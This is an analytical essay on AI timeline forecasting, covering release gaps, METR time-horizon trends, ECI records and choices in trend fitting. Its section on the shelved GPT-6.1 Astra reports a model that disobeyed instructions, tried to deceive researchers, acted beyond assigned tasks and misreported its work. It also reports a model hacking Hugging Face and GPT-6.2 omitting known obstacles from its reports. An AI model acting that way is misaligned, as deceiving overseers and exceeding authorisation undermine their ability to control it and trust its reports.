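When a reader asked Gietelink Oldenziel what his timelines had lengthened from and to, he said he had never made explicit estimates and that only his gut feeling had changed. By his own account, the people he disagreed with had only implied their predictions. Readers therefore can't check the failed forecasts or the size of his revision.

The effect of a missed forecast depends on how confident people were beforehand. Suppose someone gives 20% weight to a group with short timelines and 80% to sceptics who put the chance of working agents by spring 2024 at one in five. If the first group put that chance at 80% and no working agents appeared, its weight should fall from 20% to 6%. If the group put the chance at 30%, its weight should fall only to 18%. Someone who remembers the group as more confident than it was will lengthen her timeline too much.

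In 2025 LessWrong users disagreed about how soon people in late 2023 had expected GPT-5. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, had claimed that all seven of his predictions for 2024 were correct. One was "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, marked it false because reasoning models had appeared that year. A commenter called robo sided with Marcus on this point, recalling that people in late 2023 had talked as if GPT-5 might be a few months away. Habryka did not believe that anyone had said so. GPT-4 had been out for only about nine months by then, and it had come almost three years after GPT-3.

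Another user looked up prediction markets on GPT-5's release. The probability of a 2023 release had never risen above 13%, and it was between 2% and 7% in the last three months of that year. At the start of 2024, the median predicted release date was September 2024, and the probability of a release before the end of the year was 76%. Another commenter recalled that the median had moved to December by May.

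Habryka was therefore right that few bettors expected GPT-5 in 2023, but bettors did expect it in 2024, and it came out in August 2025. This near-term miss was moderate, since the markets had given a one-in-four chance that 2024 would end without it. *My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026*, written on 6 October 2023, also fits Habryka's account. It predicted only small improvements to LLMs for the rest of that year, with roughly 40–70% confidence in each guess.

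Even the market forecasts were about a product's name. One commenter argued that OpenAI had originally meant GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5. Another doubted this, because earlier whole-number versions had used about a hundred times the computing power of their predecessors, while GPT-4.5 had used only about ten times as much as GPT-4. Someone else noted that if OpenAI had called one of its reasoning models GPT-5, Marcus's prediction could have gone from right to wrong without any change in the technology. A further reply suggested a prediction that would have avoided this problem and been clearly correct, namely that no model released in 2024 would improve on GPT-4 through larger pretraining as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

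Written records can also be one-sided. A reader of *2023 in AI predictions* complained that it mostly listed people who expected AGI soon. Taylor replied that long timelines seemed to her the default, and that the people around her made more specific predictions about short ones. She then added several sceptics, including one who put transformative AGI by 2043 at under 1%. But predictions of AGI within three years expire first, and a prediction that it will take decades can fail early only if AGI arrives. A list of expired predictions will therefore contain many failed short-timeline predictions, even if the sceptics turn out to be wrong.

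Taylor also used a better method in the comments on her list, where she stated in advance what would change her mind and by how much. She and Paul Christiano discussed puzzles that were easy for people and hard for GPT-4, such as filling a grid with letters under a few rules. Christiano gave a 70% chance that an AI agent would solve one such grid by the end of 2024. Taylor kept seven similar problems private and expected the best model to solve fewer than four of the eight. If it did better, she said, she might conclude that short-term progress was about 1.6 times as fast as she had thought.

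### What happened to each premise

Gietelink Oldenziel described the agents of early 2024 accurately. *Grading my 2024 AI predictions* marks as correct a January 2024 forecast that public browser assistants would still be unable to work for more than 30 seconds without supervision. METR's measurements also suggest that progress was slow: GPT-4o, released fourteen months after GPT-4, had a 50% time horizon of about 9 minutes, only around twice GPT-4's. But he was writing near the end of this slow period. Horizons grew much faster from o1 onwards, and by late 2025 coding agents were doing useful work.

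By 2026 some of the missing developments had arrived, at least in programming. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicted that by the end of the year AIs would have a 50% chance of completing software jobs that would take a person years or decades, but only if the jobs were easy to check and needed few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it predicted that AIs would manage jobs that take a person hours or days. These agents therefore support the threshold argument for one kind of work, but it remains unclear how far away the threshold is for research that is hard to check.

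Gietelink Oldenziel's premise about step-by-step reasoning was reasonable as a description of prompting, because asking GPT-4 to reason in steps seemed to add little when it already did so by default. A commenter had objected that asking PaLM, an older Google model, to reason in steps raised its score on a set of problems from 18% to 57%. Gietelink Oldenziel said that this did not match his experience of GPT-4. The commenter then gave GPT-4 a school mathematics problem and found that it reasoned in steps without being asked, and did much worse when told to reply with only a number.

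But the premise was a poor guide to what would happen when developers trained models to reason better, as OpenAI did with o1, released in preview some months after the note. One participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* took the release as evidence that leading AI companies' commitment to their existing methods would not stop them from innovating when those methods ran into diminishing returns. Gietelink Oldenziel had treated a year of weak add-ons as evidence about the whole field, but some of the important work was not yet public.

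His view that capability depends mostly on the underlying model and little on the software around it has held up better, since the large gains came with new models. His doubts about pretraining also seemed right for a while. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged that GPT-5 probably did not use a much better pretrained model, which was some evidence that OpenAI expected more from RL. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, some observers argued that larger pretraining runs still improved capability, though they had to guess the model's size.

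The broader question of whether LLMs will scale to AGI is still open, and better agents have not changed every skeptic's mind. In a comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Thane Ruthenis called rapid progress in AI indisputable but was more confident than ever that LLMs would not reach AGI. He still gave about a 20% chance to outcomes in which LLMs transform the world or destroy it. On his view, a better coding agent is weak evidence about AGI, because he expects LLMs to keep improving at coding without reaching AGI.

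## How gaps between model releases affect the evidence

When Gietelink Oldenziel conceded in early 2024 that his doubts might be premature, GPT-4 was about a year old and OpenAI had not released a successor. A common reply to forecasters in that position is that they are judging the field by an old model and should wait for the next one. This reply, the product-cycle defence, is sometimes right. Anyone can use the age of the best public model and the assumed speed of progress to calculate how large a shortfall it can explain.

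### From steady progress to a staircase

Suppose a laboratory releases one model a year, and the time horizon of its models doubles steadily every 210 days, roughly the long-run rate in METR's data. It starts by releasing a model with a one-hour horizon. After 210 days it could release a two-hour model, but the public still has the one-hour one. By day 365 the laboratory has reached 2^(365/210), or about 3.3 hours, and it releases that model. On a graph, the best public horizon stays flat for a year, jumps from 1 hour to 3.3, and then goes flat again, even though the laboratory's progress is a smooth curve.

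Just before a release, the best public model lags the trend by a factor of 2^(g/D), where g is the time since the last release and D is the trend's doubling time.

| Time since last release | Lag, 210-day doubling | Lag, 120-day doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| 2 years | 11 | 68 |

METR's intervals are so wide that a lag of 1.2 is far too small to notice, but a lag of 3.3 could easily make a trend that still holds look as if it had ended.

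Gaps between releases also distort measured growth rates. The true rate here is 3.3-fold a year, measured from one release day to the next. Measuring from the day after one release to the day before the next shows no growth, but starting two days earlier and ending two days later shows elevenfold growth, because that period includes both releases.

The effect on a timeline depends on which mistake the forecaster makes. Suppose her milestone is a 128-hour horizon, which is seven doublings, or about four years, from the one-hour model. Just before the next release, a year later, the milestone is three years away. If she treats the one-hour model as the current state of the art, she will estimate four years, which is off by only the model's age. If she also concludes from the year without measured gains that progress has halved in speed, she will estimate eight years.

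Other laboratories shorten the steps only if they are close to the frontier. Suppose a second laboratory also releases once a year, halfway between the first one's releases. If its technology is six months behind, its new model only matches the best public model. If it is three months behind, its new model improves on the best public model by about a third.

### Numbered GPT models and the record across laboratories

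OpenAI's numbered GPT models are the clearest real example of progress arriving in steps. GPT-2 came 248 days after GPT-1, GPT-3 came 469 days after that, and GPT-4 took another 1,020. Each wait was about twice the one before. Anyone who extended the pattern would have expected GPT-5 in the autumn of 2028, but it came only 877 days after GPT-4.

Frick (2023) reported in *INFER forecasters* in May 2023 that the crowd on the forecasting platform INFER gave GPT-5 a 4% chance of arriving that year. One participant, who put it at 1%, cited the lengthening waits between releases and the cost of training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just told Congress that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to in the next six months. Because a release was already so unlikely, a year without GPT-5 was almost no evidence of slow progress.

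By 2025, the numbered GPT models were a poor guide to the state of AI. Someone who looked only at those models in July 2025 would have judged AI by GPT-4, although o3's horizon was already about thirty times as long.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led public models on the index for roughly a year. The next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leading model changed 17 times from February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

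Epoch AI's dated list of records, which runs to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, shows the same pattern. The sixteen leads after GPT-4's and before Fable 5's each lasted between 16 and 104 days. OpenAI set 12 of the 17 new records, Anthropic 3 and Google 2, so competition was not the main reason the leads were short. If the other companies' models are left out, OpenAI still beat its own best score about every eight weeks from April 2024 onwards. The product-cycle defence was therefore weak even for someone who followed only OpenAI, provided they counted all its models.

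Individual lead changes are less reliable than the overall pattern. On the same list, the ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or just under two points every seven weeks, while the 90% interval around Fable 5's score extends about three points either way. Some of the 17 lead changes may therefore be noise.

The defence works best when a forecaster has been watching one laboratory or product line that has gone a long time without a release. It fails when several leading laboratories, or one that releases often, keep replacing the best public model. In 2023 it could excuse a factor of about three, but by 2026 it could usually excuse only a factor of 1.2 or 1.3.

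### The lull of 2023 and early 2024

A gap between releases explains only part of GPT-4's long lead. If progress had continued steadily but gone unreleased, the next models should have returned to the trend. At a 210-day doubling time, GPT-4o should have had about four times GPT-4's time horizon, but it had only about twice. Claude 3 Opus came out almost a year after GPT-4 and scored only 0.3 ECI points higher. Even at the slower rate that Epoch AI finds for non-reasoning models, 6 points a year, the gain should have been nearly 6 points.

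Claude 3 Opus is weaker evidence of a slowdown than OpenAI's small improvement with GPT-4o, because Anthropic started from behind. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 had scored 118 the previous November, so the company gained 8 points in about three months, mostly by catching up.

In an early 2025 essay, Epoch AI attributed the slower progress after GPT-4 to computing power. GPT-4 was trained with about ten times as much as earlier models, and nearly every leading model over the next two years used a similar amount or less. Gains during that period came from better algorithms and data. On this account, progress inside the laboratories was itself uneven, with a large step followed by a slow stretch.

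The essay argued that such pauses are normal even if scaling still works. While algorithms keep improving, the same computing power will produce a better model next year, so a company has reason to delay its next large run. The run also needs new engineering and a lot of hardware. A cluster can cost ten times as much as the training run, because its chips last for years and the run takes months, so a $300 million model may need $3 billion of equipment. Even xAI, which built unusually quickly, took four months to bring 100,000 chips online.

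Many of these constraints affect all the leading companies at about the same time. A gap in releases at several companies is still better evidence of a slowdown than a gap at one, but the gaps are not independent evidence if the companies are all waiting for the same generation of hardware.

Anyone who took GPT-4o's result as the start of a permanent slowdown would have been wrong. By December 2024, extrapolating from GPT-4 at METR's long-run rate gave a time horizon of a little over half an hour, and o1 reached about 40 minutes. This test favors the trend, because METR fitted that rate partly to these same models. Even so, someone who had halved their estimate of the speed of progress in May 2024 had good reason to undo that change seven months later. The people who had said to wait were right about what would happen, but much of o1's improvement came from a new training method that few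 outsiders had known was coming.

### Announced, restricted and internal models

The length of a gap also depends on when a model counts as available. OpenAI released the full version of o1 in ChatGPT on 5 December 2024 and announced o3 on 20 December, but did not release o3 until 16 April 2025. Epoch AI's list dates o1 from 17 December, when developers got access through OpenAI's API, and counted from that date it held the ECI record for 104 days. If a forecaster instead counts from announcements, and assumes that o3 was as good in December as when it was released, o1's lead shrinks to 15 days, even counted from its ChatGPT release, and o3 holds the record for almost six months, until June.

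A model's announcement date is better for judging what AI developers can do, and its release date is better for judging what a business or an independent tester could have used. A forecaster who uses the announcement date for a good new model and the release date for a disappointing one will get a trend that is too steep.

A model may also reach selected customers before the public. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws before its public release. It says 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. More people may also have been searching for flaws by then, but the spike suggests outsiders can sometimes detect a restricted model by its effects.

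GPT-6 Astra passed through several of these stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests, after deciding that the model might reach the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. On 3 September OpenAI gave it to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users within days. Only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest hacking abilities. Someone who tested the ordinary version would therefore have underestimated what OpenAI had built, even if they tested it soon after release.

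Better internal models can explain why public models have fallen below a trend only if the company's lead over its own public releases has grown. If that lead is always three months, the internal models are always about 1.35 times better at a 210-day doubling time, and the public models still improve at the full rate. If the lead grows from three months to seven, the public models fall four months behind where they would have been, and they fall no further behind unless the lead grows again.

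A model's version number also does not track its size or how much it improves on earlier models. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, xAI's Grok 4 used more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5, yet it scored lower on the ECI. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, o1-mini and o1 raised the record ECI score the most, by more than 6 points each, and neither has a GPT number. GPT-5 raised the record by only 2.5 points.

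GPT-5 scored nearly 24 points higher than GPT-4. Epoch AI compared benchmark gains across the two generations and found large improvements both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But nine other models had held the ECI record between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the public had already seen most of the second improvement when GPT-5 came out.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a release for safety reasons, a rare case in which the cause of a gap between models is partly known. GPT-6 Astra had come a little under two months after the GPT-5.6 models. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* suggested that Astra might be the company's last major model for a while, because OpenAI had decided in August to slow its frontier work after one of its models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

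OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model was supposed to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. In internal tests, it had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. If those reports are right, an outsider who saw no new Astra in October would have been wrong to infer that OpenAI could not build a more capable one.

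Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. At a 210-day doubling time, that wait produces a lag of a factor of about 1.3. Even if GPT-6.1 would have come out on 1 October, its cancellation delayed the next public release by at most 47 days, or a factor of about 1.2. A forecaster who moved her timeline back by a year because of the cancellation would have greatly overreacted.

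The new model also gave no sign that OpenAI's progress had stalled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's safety report, which describes it as the first model OpenAI has released externally that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. That wording leaves open whether an internal model met the threshold earlier. OpenAI also told Bloomberg that the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of professional work. But these are the company's claims, and nobody outside OpenAI has published a measurement of GPT-6.1 to compare the new model with.

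OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Unlike holding back a finished model for a few weeks, which only hides progress already made, the pause slowed progress itself. A forecaster should add the lost weeks to her dates, but the pause is not evidence that the training methods have stopped working.

The failures that stopped GPT-6.1 may also affect when the Automated Coder milestone is reached. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done. An AI company could hardly replace its software engineers with a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports the results, so if the problem persists, that is a reason to expect an Automated Coder later. The release of GPT-6.2 does not settle whether it will persist. According to the safety report,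 GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

### Telling a low from a slowdown

During a gap, the most useful question is whether the top ECI score across all laboratories has stood unusually long. Since GPT-4 lost the ECI lead, no completed lead on Epoch AI's list has lasted longer than 104 days. A six-month record would be well outside this range and worth investigating, even if one company had a good reason for its delay. It would be weaker evidence about how fast AI could still improve if several companies had paused for safety reasons or were waiting for the same chips.

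Once a new model is released, its score is stronger evidence about the trend than the length of the wait. In the yearly example, the new model would score 3.3 times as high as the last one if progress had stayed steady, but only 1.8 times as high if progress had slowed to half speed, with a doubling time of 420 days. Since the new model could beat last year's in either case, a forecaster should compare its score with what the trend predicts for its release date. Forecasters should also look at new models from several laboratories, because one weak release may reflect a failed training run or a company that has fallen behind.

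The summer of 2026 shows why a single weak release is not enough to conclude that progress has slowed. Claude Fable 5 took the ECI record on 9 June with a score of 162.5. In July, two strong laboratories released models that scored slightly lower, GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1 and Claude Opus 5 at 161.6. But at 14 points a year, the trend had risen by less than two points since Fable 5, and Opus 5's 90% interval reached 164.7, so both results were compatible with steady progress. Even if Fable 5 kept the record until GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, its lead would have lasted 86 days, which is shorter than two of the leads since 2024.

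By contrast, if the record had stood for six months and each laboratory's next flagship model had then scored 5 or 6 points below the trend, a release gap would have been a poor explanation for the shortfall.

### Whether "wait for the next model" can go on for ever

The prospect of a better next model can explain only a limited shortfall, which depends on how old the latest model is. If the latest model is seven weeks old and the doubling time is 210 days, the wait accounts for a shortfall of a factor of 1.2. Forecasters could cite the next model to excuse any result, but only by ignoring this arithmetic. If a model released today is half as good as the trend predicted, the wait explains none of the shortfall, and the forecaster already has evidence against the trend.

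Missed forecasts are easiest to excuse when people restart the trend from each new model. Suppose progress falls to half speed while a defender of the trend still expects the horizon to grow 3.3-fold a year. The first annual release falls short of the original trend by a factor of 1.8, the second by 3.3 and the third by 6.1. If he draws a new trend line from each disappointing model, he will see a shortfall of only 1.8 each time and can blame it on bad luck. If he keeps the original line, he will see the shortfall grow. Keeping the line also helps him avoid overreacting to one weak model. If the next model returns to the line, as o1 did after GPT-4o, he should regain most of his confidence in the trend.

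Progress in unreleased models could explain why his shortfall grows every year only if the gap between internal and public models also grew every year. In this example, that gap would have to be about a year and a half wider by the third release. It would be surprising for competing companies to hold back their best products for longer and longer, and some sign of it would probably come from employees or customers, or appear in safety reports.

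Forecasters can make this argument more carefully by stating why the next model should be better, how much better, and by when. The Epoch AI essay did this in early 2025, when many observers were disappointed with progress since GPT-4. It assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every five months, so a tenfold increase in computing power was worth about 17 months of algorithmic progress. Ten more months of ordinary algorithmic progress would bring the total to more than two years' worth by the end of 2025, so the essay predicted a jump at least as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

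On the ECI, that earlier jump was between 8 and 13 points, depending on the version of GPT-3.5. The record rose by 12.4 points between o1 and the end of 2025, so the gain was about as large as predicted, but no single release added more than 3 points. Part of the gain probably came from reasoning training, so it does not prove that computing power was the cause.

The essay also made a narrower prediction that better isolates the effect of scale. It predicted that OpenAI's next large base model would improve on GPT-4o by about as much as xAI's Grok 3 improved on Grok 2, which had used a tenth to a fifteenth of Grok 3's computing power. Grok 3 scored 8.3 points above Grok 2, and GPT-4.5, which disappointed many of its users, scored the same amount above the latest GPT-4o.

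## Extending a trend after a weak result

Suppose a new model scores well below the trend on the day it comes out, so its age explains none of the shortfall. To extend the trend, a forecaster can draw a line with the same slope from a lower starting point, or she can make the line flatter. Starting lower usually delays her predicted date by a few months, while a flatter line can delay it by years.

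### The exponential model

The standard model of time horizons assumes that they double at regular intervals:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/D)

H0 is the horizon on the starting date, t is the number of days since then, and D is the doubling time in days. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns this curve into a straight line with a slope of 1/D:

log2 H(t) = log2 H0 + t/D

Forecasters plot the models' horizons on a scale where each equal step upwards is a doubling, find the straight line that best fits the points, and extend it. The time needed to reach a target horizon T is then:

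t = D × log2(T/H0)

METR first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 137 minutes in August 2025. A horizon of a working month, about 167 hours, is 73 times as long, or about 6.2 doublings. The date AI reaches that horizon therefore depends on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Time for 6.2 doublings | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 days | METR's original "seven months" | 3.6 years | Early 2029 |
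| 170 days | Close to METR's fit since 2023 on its old tasks | 2.9 years | Mid-2028 |
| 135 days | Close to METR's fit since 2023 on its enlarged task set | 2.3 years | Late 2027 |
| 89 days | METR's fit since 2024 on the enlarged set | 1.5 years | Early 2027 |

These are dates for a 50% chance of success on well-specified software tasks, not for AGI, and task length is measured by how long people new to the project take. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gave GPT-5's horizon at 80% reliability as 25 minutes, which is 8.6 doublings short of a working month. At 135 days per doubling, requiring 80% reliability moves the date from late 2027 to autumn 2028.

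### A miss in level and a change in slope

Suppose a new model's horizon is half of what the line predicted, but later models improve at the old rate. The forecaster needs one extra doubling, so her forecast date moves later by one doubling time, however far away the target is. That is about three months if the doubling time is 89 days and about seven months if it is 210 days.

Now suppose the model was weak because progress has slowed to half speed, so each remaining doubling takes twice as long. If the original doubling time was 135 days, reaching a working month would take 4.6 years instead of 2.3, a delay of 2.3 years. A target twice as many doublings away would be delayed by 4.6 years.

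The starting level of a projection affects the forecast date much less than the growth rate does. METR revised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon from 138 minutes to 214, a difference of about two-thirds of a doubling. Starting from the higher figure brings forward the projected date for a time horizon of one working month by two months at the fastest rate in the table and four and a half months at the slowest. Switching between those two rates moves the date by two years.

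One weak result looks the same whether a trend has slowed or is continuing, and comparing it with the previous model's result does not help much. In the figures tdo listed, o3 had a 50% horizon of 92 minutes, Grok 4 had 110 and GPT-5 had 137. The implied doubling time is 197 days from o3's release to GPT-5's, but 92 days from Grok 4's release to GPT-5's. Someone could therefore have used GPT-5 to argue either that the old slow trend had returned or that the fast one was continuing.

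### The fitting window

A trend fitted to many models is steadier, but its slope depends on the year the fit starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 196.5 days for models since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024. Extrapolating from GPT-5's 137-minute time horizon at these rates gives a horizon of one working month in December 2028, October 2027 and February 2027, respectively.

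Fitting a trend to a long window averages out bad measurements but mixes periods in which developers used different methods. A short window can pick up a real change sooner, but a single poor result can also change the slope much more. Suppose nine models come out at three-month intervals, all exactly on a 135-day trend except the last, which has half the expected horizon. A line through all nine has a doubling time of 150 days, and the forecaster's predicted wait for a horizon of one working month grows from 2.3 years to 2.7. If she fits only the last three models, the doubling time becomes about 520 days and the wait grows to ten years.

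This is a practical problem because the intervals around METR's estimates are wide. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out fifteen months later and was clearly better. The essay concludes that METR's chart shows the trend over several years but not over short periods. Even METR's fit since 2023 has an interval of 107 to 161 days, which puts the working-month date anywhere from spring 2027 to spring 2028.

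The choice of tasks also affects the slope. On METR's old task set, the doubling time was 165 days for the trend since 2023 and 109 days for the trend since 2024. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Lowering early points and raising later ones makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The long-run doubling time hardly changed, but METR had kept the old estimates for models released before 2023.

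A forecaster can choose the window of data after seeing the results, so she should either fix it beforehand or report the date that each window gives. If she used the trend fitted to data since 2019 until GPT-5 came out, then switched to the trend since 2024, the switch would shorten her timeline by almost two years even if she had learned nothing about GPT-5.

### Errors at the top of METR's scale

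METR's newest estimates have the most effect on projections from a short trend line, and they are also the least certain. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical method, which had penalised steep curves and so made each model's success rate appear to fall too gradually as tasks got longer. Strong models pass most of METR's tasks, and a curve that falls too gradually reaches 50% at too long a task length, so the mistake inflated their horizons. METR (2026), a post on its modelling assumptions, reports that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. A 20% cut delays a projection by about a month if horizons double every 89 days, and by about ten weeks if they double every 210 days.

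The same post shows that the method can give strange results near the top of the scale. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person only a few minutes. When METR's analyst changed the model's record to show it passing every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The altered record was strictly better, but removing the easy failures let the fitted curve fall more steeply, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

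Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the set, reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning research tasks where the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, so the high scores may reflect real ability, but they show that a few tasks can change the estimate substantially.

METR's task lengths are uncertain too. The analyst estimated that when METR guesses a task's length instead of timing people on it, the guess is within a factor of four of the true length about 80% of the time. The tasks with the longest guessed lengths are likely to include overestimates. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by another 25–40%, though the analyst was very unsure how much.

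The biggest problem is a shortage of tasks. METR had only about 230, and none took a person more than 30 hours. *How to game the METR plot* counted just 14 in the original set that took between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 were improving. METR's progress report for February 2026 described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. METR added its warning about horizons above 16 hours in May, with its result for Claude Mythos Preview.

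These errors mainly affect the newest models, so they change the estimated growth rate as well as the level. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, a period of six months, the horizon doubled about every 104 days. Using the lower estimate for Opus 4.6, which comes from private tasks alone, raises the doubling time to about 180 days. Over the fourteen months from o1 to Opus 4.6, the same change raises the doubling time only from about 100 days to 125.

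### Four readings of 2024 and 2025

After the slow year that followed GPT-4, horizons grew quickly. Forecasters could explain the same data points in at least four ways.

Progress may have moved to a faster trend that will last. Or developers may have learned to train reasoning models, which raised performance once, and the old seven-month trend then resumed from a higher level. In that case, a line fitted across the jump is too steep. Suppose horizons double every 210 days for two years and also jump fourfold in the middle. A line drawn between the models at either end of the period would give a doubling time of about 133 days, but that rate wouldn't continue without another jump.

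On the third account, growth is steeper than exponential, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Its proponents think that an agent needs nearly the same skills for a two-month project as for a one-month project, or that better AI speeds up its own development. If the first doubling takes D days and each later one takes a fraction r less than the one before, any number of doublings takes at most D/r days in total. If a 135-day doubling time shrinks by 10% with each doubling, the horizon reaches one working month in May 2027 instead of late 2027, and becomes infinite in April 2029. With 5% shrinkage it becomes infinite at the end of 2032, and with 15% in January 2028, almost five years earlier. Mowshowitz warns in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that small differences in acceleration can produce dramatic differences in dates.

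The fourth account is that progress was approaching a plateau. Growth that will eventually level off looks exponential at first, so early data give almost no information about where the ceiling is. METR declined to fit a curve that levels off because it had seen no slowing and because small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. It had also tested a straight line and a steeper-than-exponential curve on models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than either.

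The table below starts from GPT-5's revised horizon of 214 minutes and shows what an example of each account predicts.

| Account | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting faster trend, 89-day doubling | 15 hours | 61 hours |
| Single jump, then 210-day doubling | 6.5 hours | 12 hours |
| 89-day doubling, each 10% shorter than the last | 16 hours | 115 hours |
| Fast growth levelling off at 8 hours | 6 hours | 7.5 hours |

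Claude Opus 4.6 came out six months after GPT-5, and all four predictions for it fall within METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours. After a year the predictions differ much more, but two of them are far above the 16 hours that METR could measure.

The 80% horizon is more useful here because it takes longer to reach the top of the scale. When METR published GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025, a commenter under tdo's post called it strong evidence against the steeper-than-exponential curve published with *AI 2027*, which put the horizon at four hours by the end of that year. The commenter did not expect any model released in 2025 to come close, and none did. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* shows METR's 80% horizon at about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, a few months later than on the curve.

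Going from 25 minutes to four hours in about eight months takes more than three doublings, or one every 75 days. METR's changes to its method account for some of that. Even if those changes alone had doubled GPT-5's figure, the doubling time would be about three and a half months. This is hard to reconcile with a single jump in 2024 followed by the old trend, and harder still with a plateau. Mythos Preview may have been a second jump, caused by a larger pretrained model, but a trend can consist of jumps. The dispute would then be about whether developers will find the next jump soon enough to continue the trend.

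*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives a reason to discount part of the growth in 2024. The paper re-estimates how difficult METR's 228 tasks are for 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. Difficulty hardly rises among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o was in this easy range and o1 had just come out of it, so a fit that starts in 2024 includes some easy doublings at the beginning. Fithian finds that difficulty rises steadily above 30 minutes. The result therefore casts less doubt on the growth from o1 to Opus 4.6.

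Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) supports a faster trend without relying on task lengths. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 15 points a year from April 2024, about 90% faster than the earlier rate of about 8. The record rose by another 12.4 points between o1's release and the end of 2025, whereas growth should have returned to the old rate if o1 had caused only a single jump.

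Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, a gain of 8 points a year implies a doubling every 228 days, close to METR's long-run rate, and 15 points a year implies one every 122 days, close to its more recent rate. This agreement is weaker than it looks because the rule was fitted to models METR had tested.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to any such comparison because no measure of AI capability has equal units, unlike a thermometer, where each degree is the same increase in temperature. A steady gain of 15 points a year could therefore hide progress that is speeding up or slowing down. This objection is strongest against claims about AI ability in general. It is weaker against a forecast on a single scale, such as next December's ECI record, because anyone can check whether the trend continued. The objection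 applies again when the forecaster has to say what score corresponds to an Automated Coder.

### Whether the inputs can keep growing

A trend line doesn't show what caused the trend. If developers achieved the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 by using up something that was easy to obtain only at the start, growth will slow even though every point on the line is accurate.

Toby Ord has argued that this is what happened. Part of the gain from reasoning models comes from letting them think longer. Developers pay for better pretraining once, but a model that thinks ten times longer costs about ten times as much every time someone uses it. Ord also argues that RL is a very inefficient way to train, because a model may work for hours on a task and then learn only whether the result was right or wrong, whereas in pretraining it gets feedback on every word it predicts. Using charts that OpenAI published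 with o1, he estimated that RL training needed about 10,000 times as much computing power to produce the same gain as 100 times as much thinking.

RL nevertheless seemed to take little compute at first because developers were doing so little of it. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute and RL uses 1, and each tenfold increase in RL brings the same improvement. The first increase raises the total from 101 to 110, the second to 200, and the third to 1,100. The first two improvements might arrive within months of each other, and a chart of capability against time would not show a forecaster that the third requires another 900 units, four and a half times the previous total.

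Anders Cairns Woodruff replied in 2026 to the worry that AI agents were becoming unaffordable. He accepted that the cost per task had risen sharply, but said this was because the models were doing longer tasks, which people also charge more for. He argued that frontier AI had not become more expensive relative to the human labour it would replace, and that it was doing METR's tasks for a small fraction of what people would cost.

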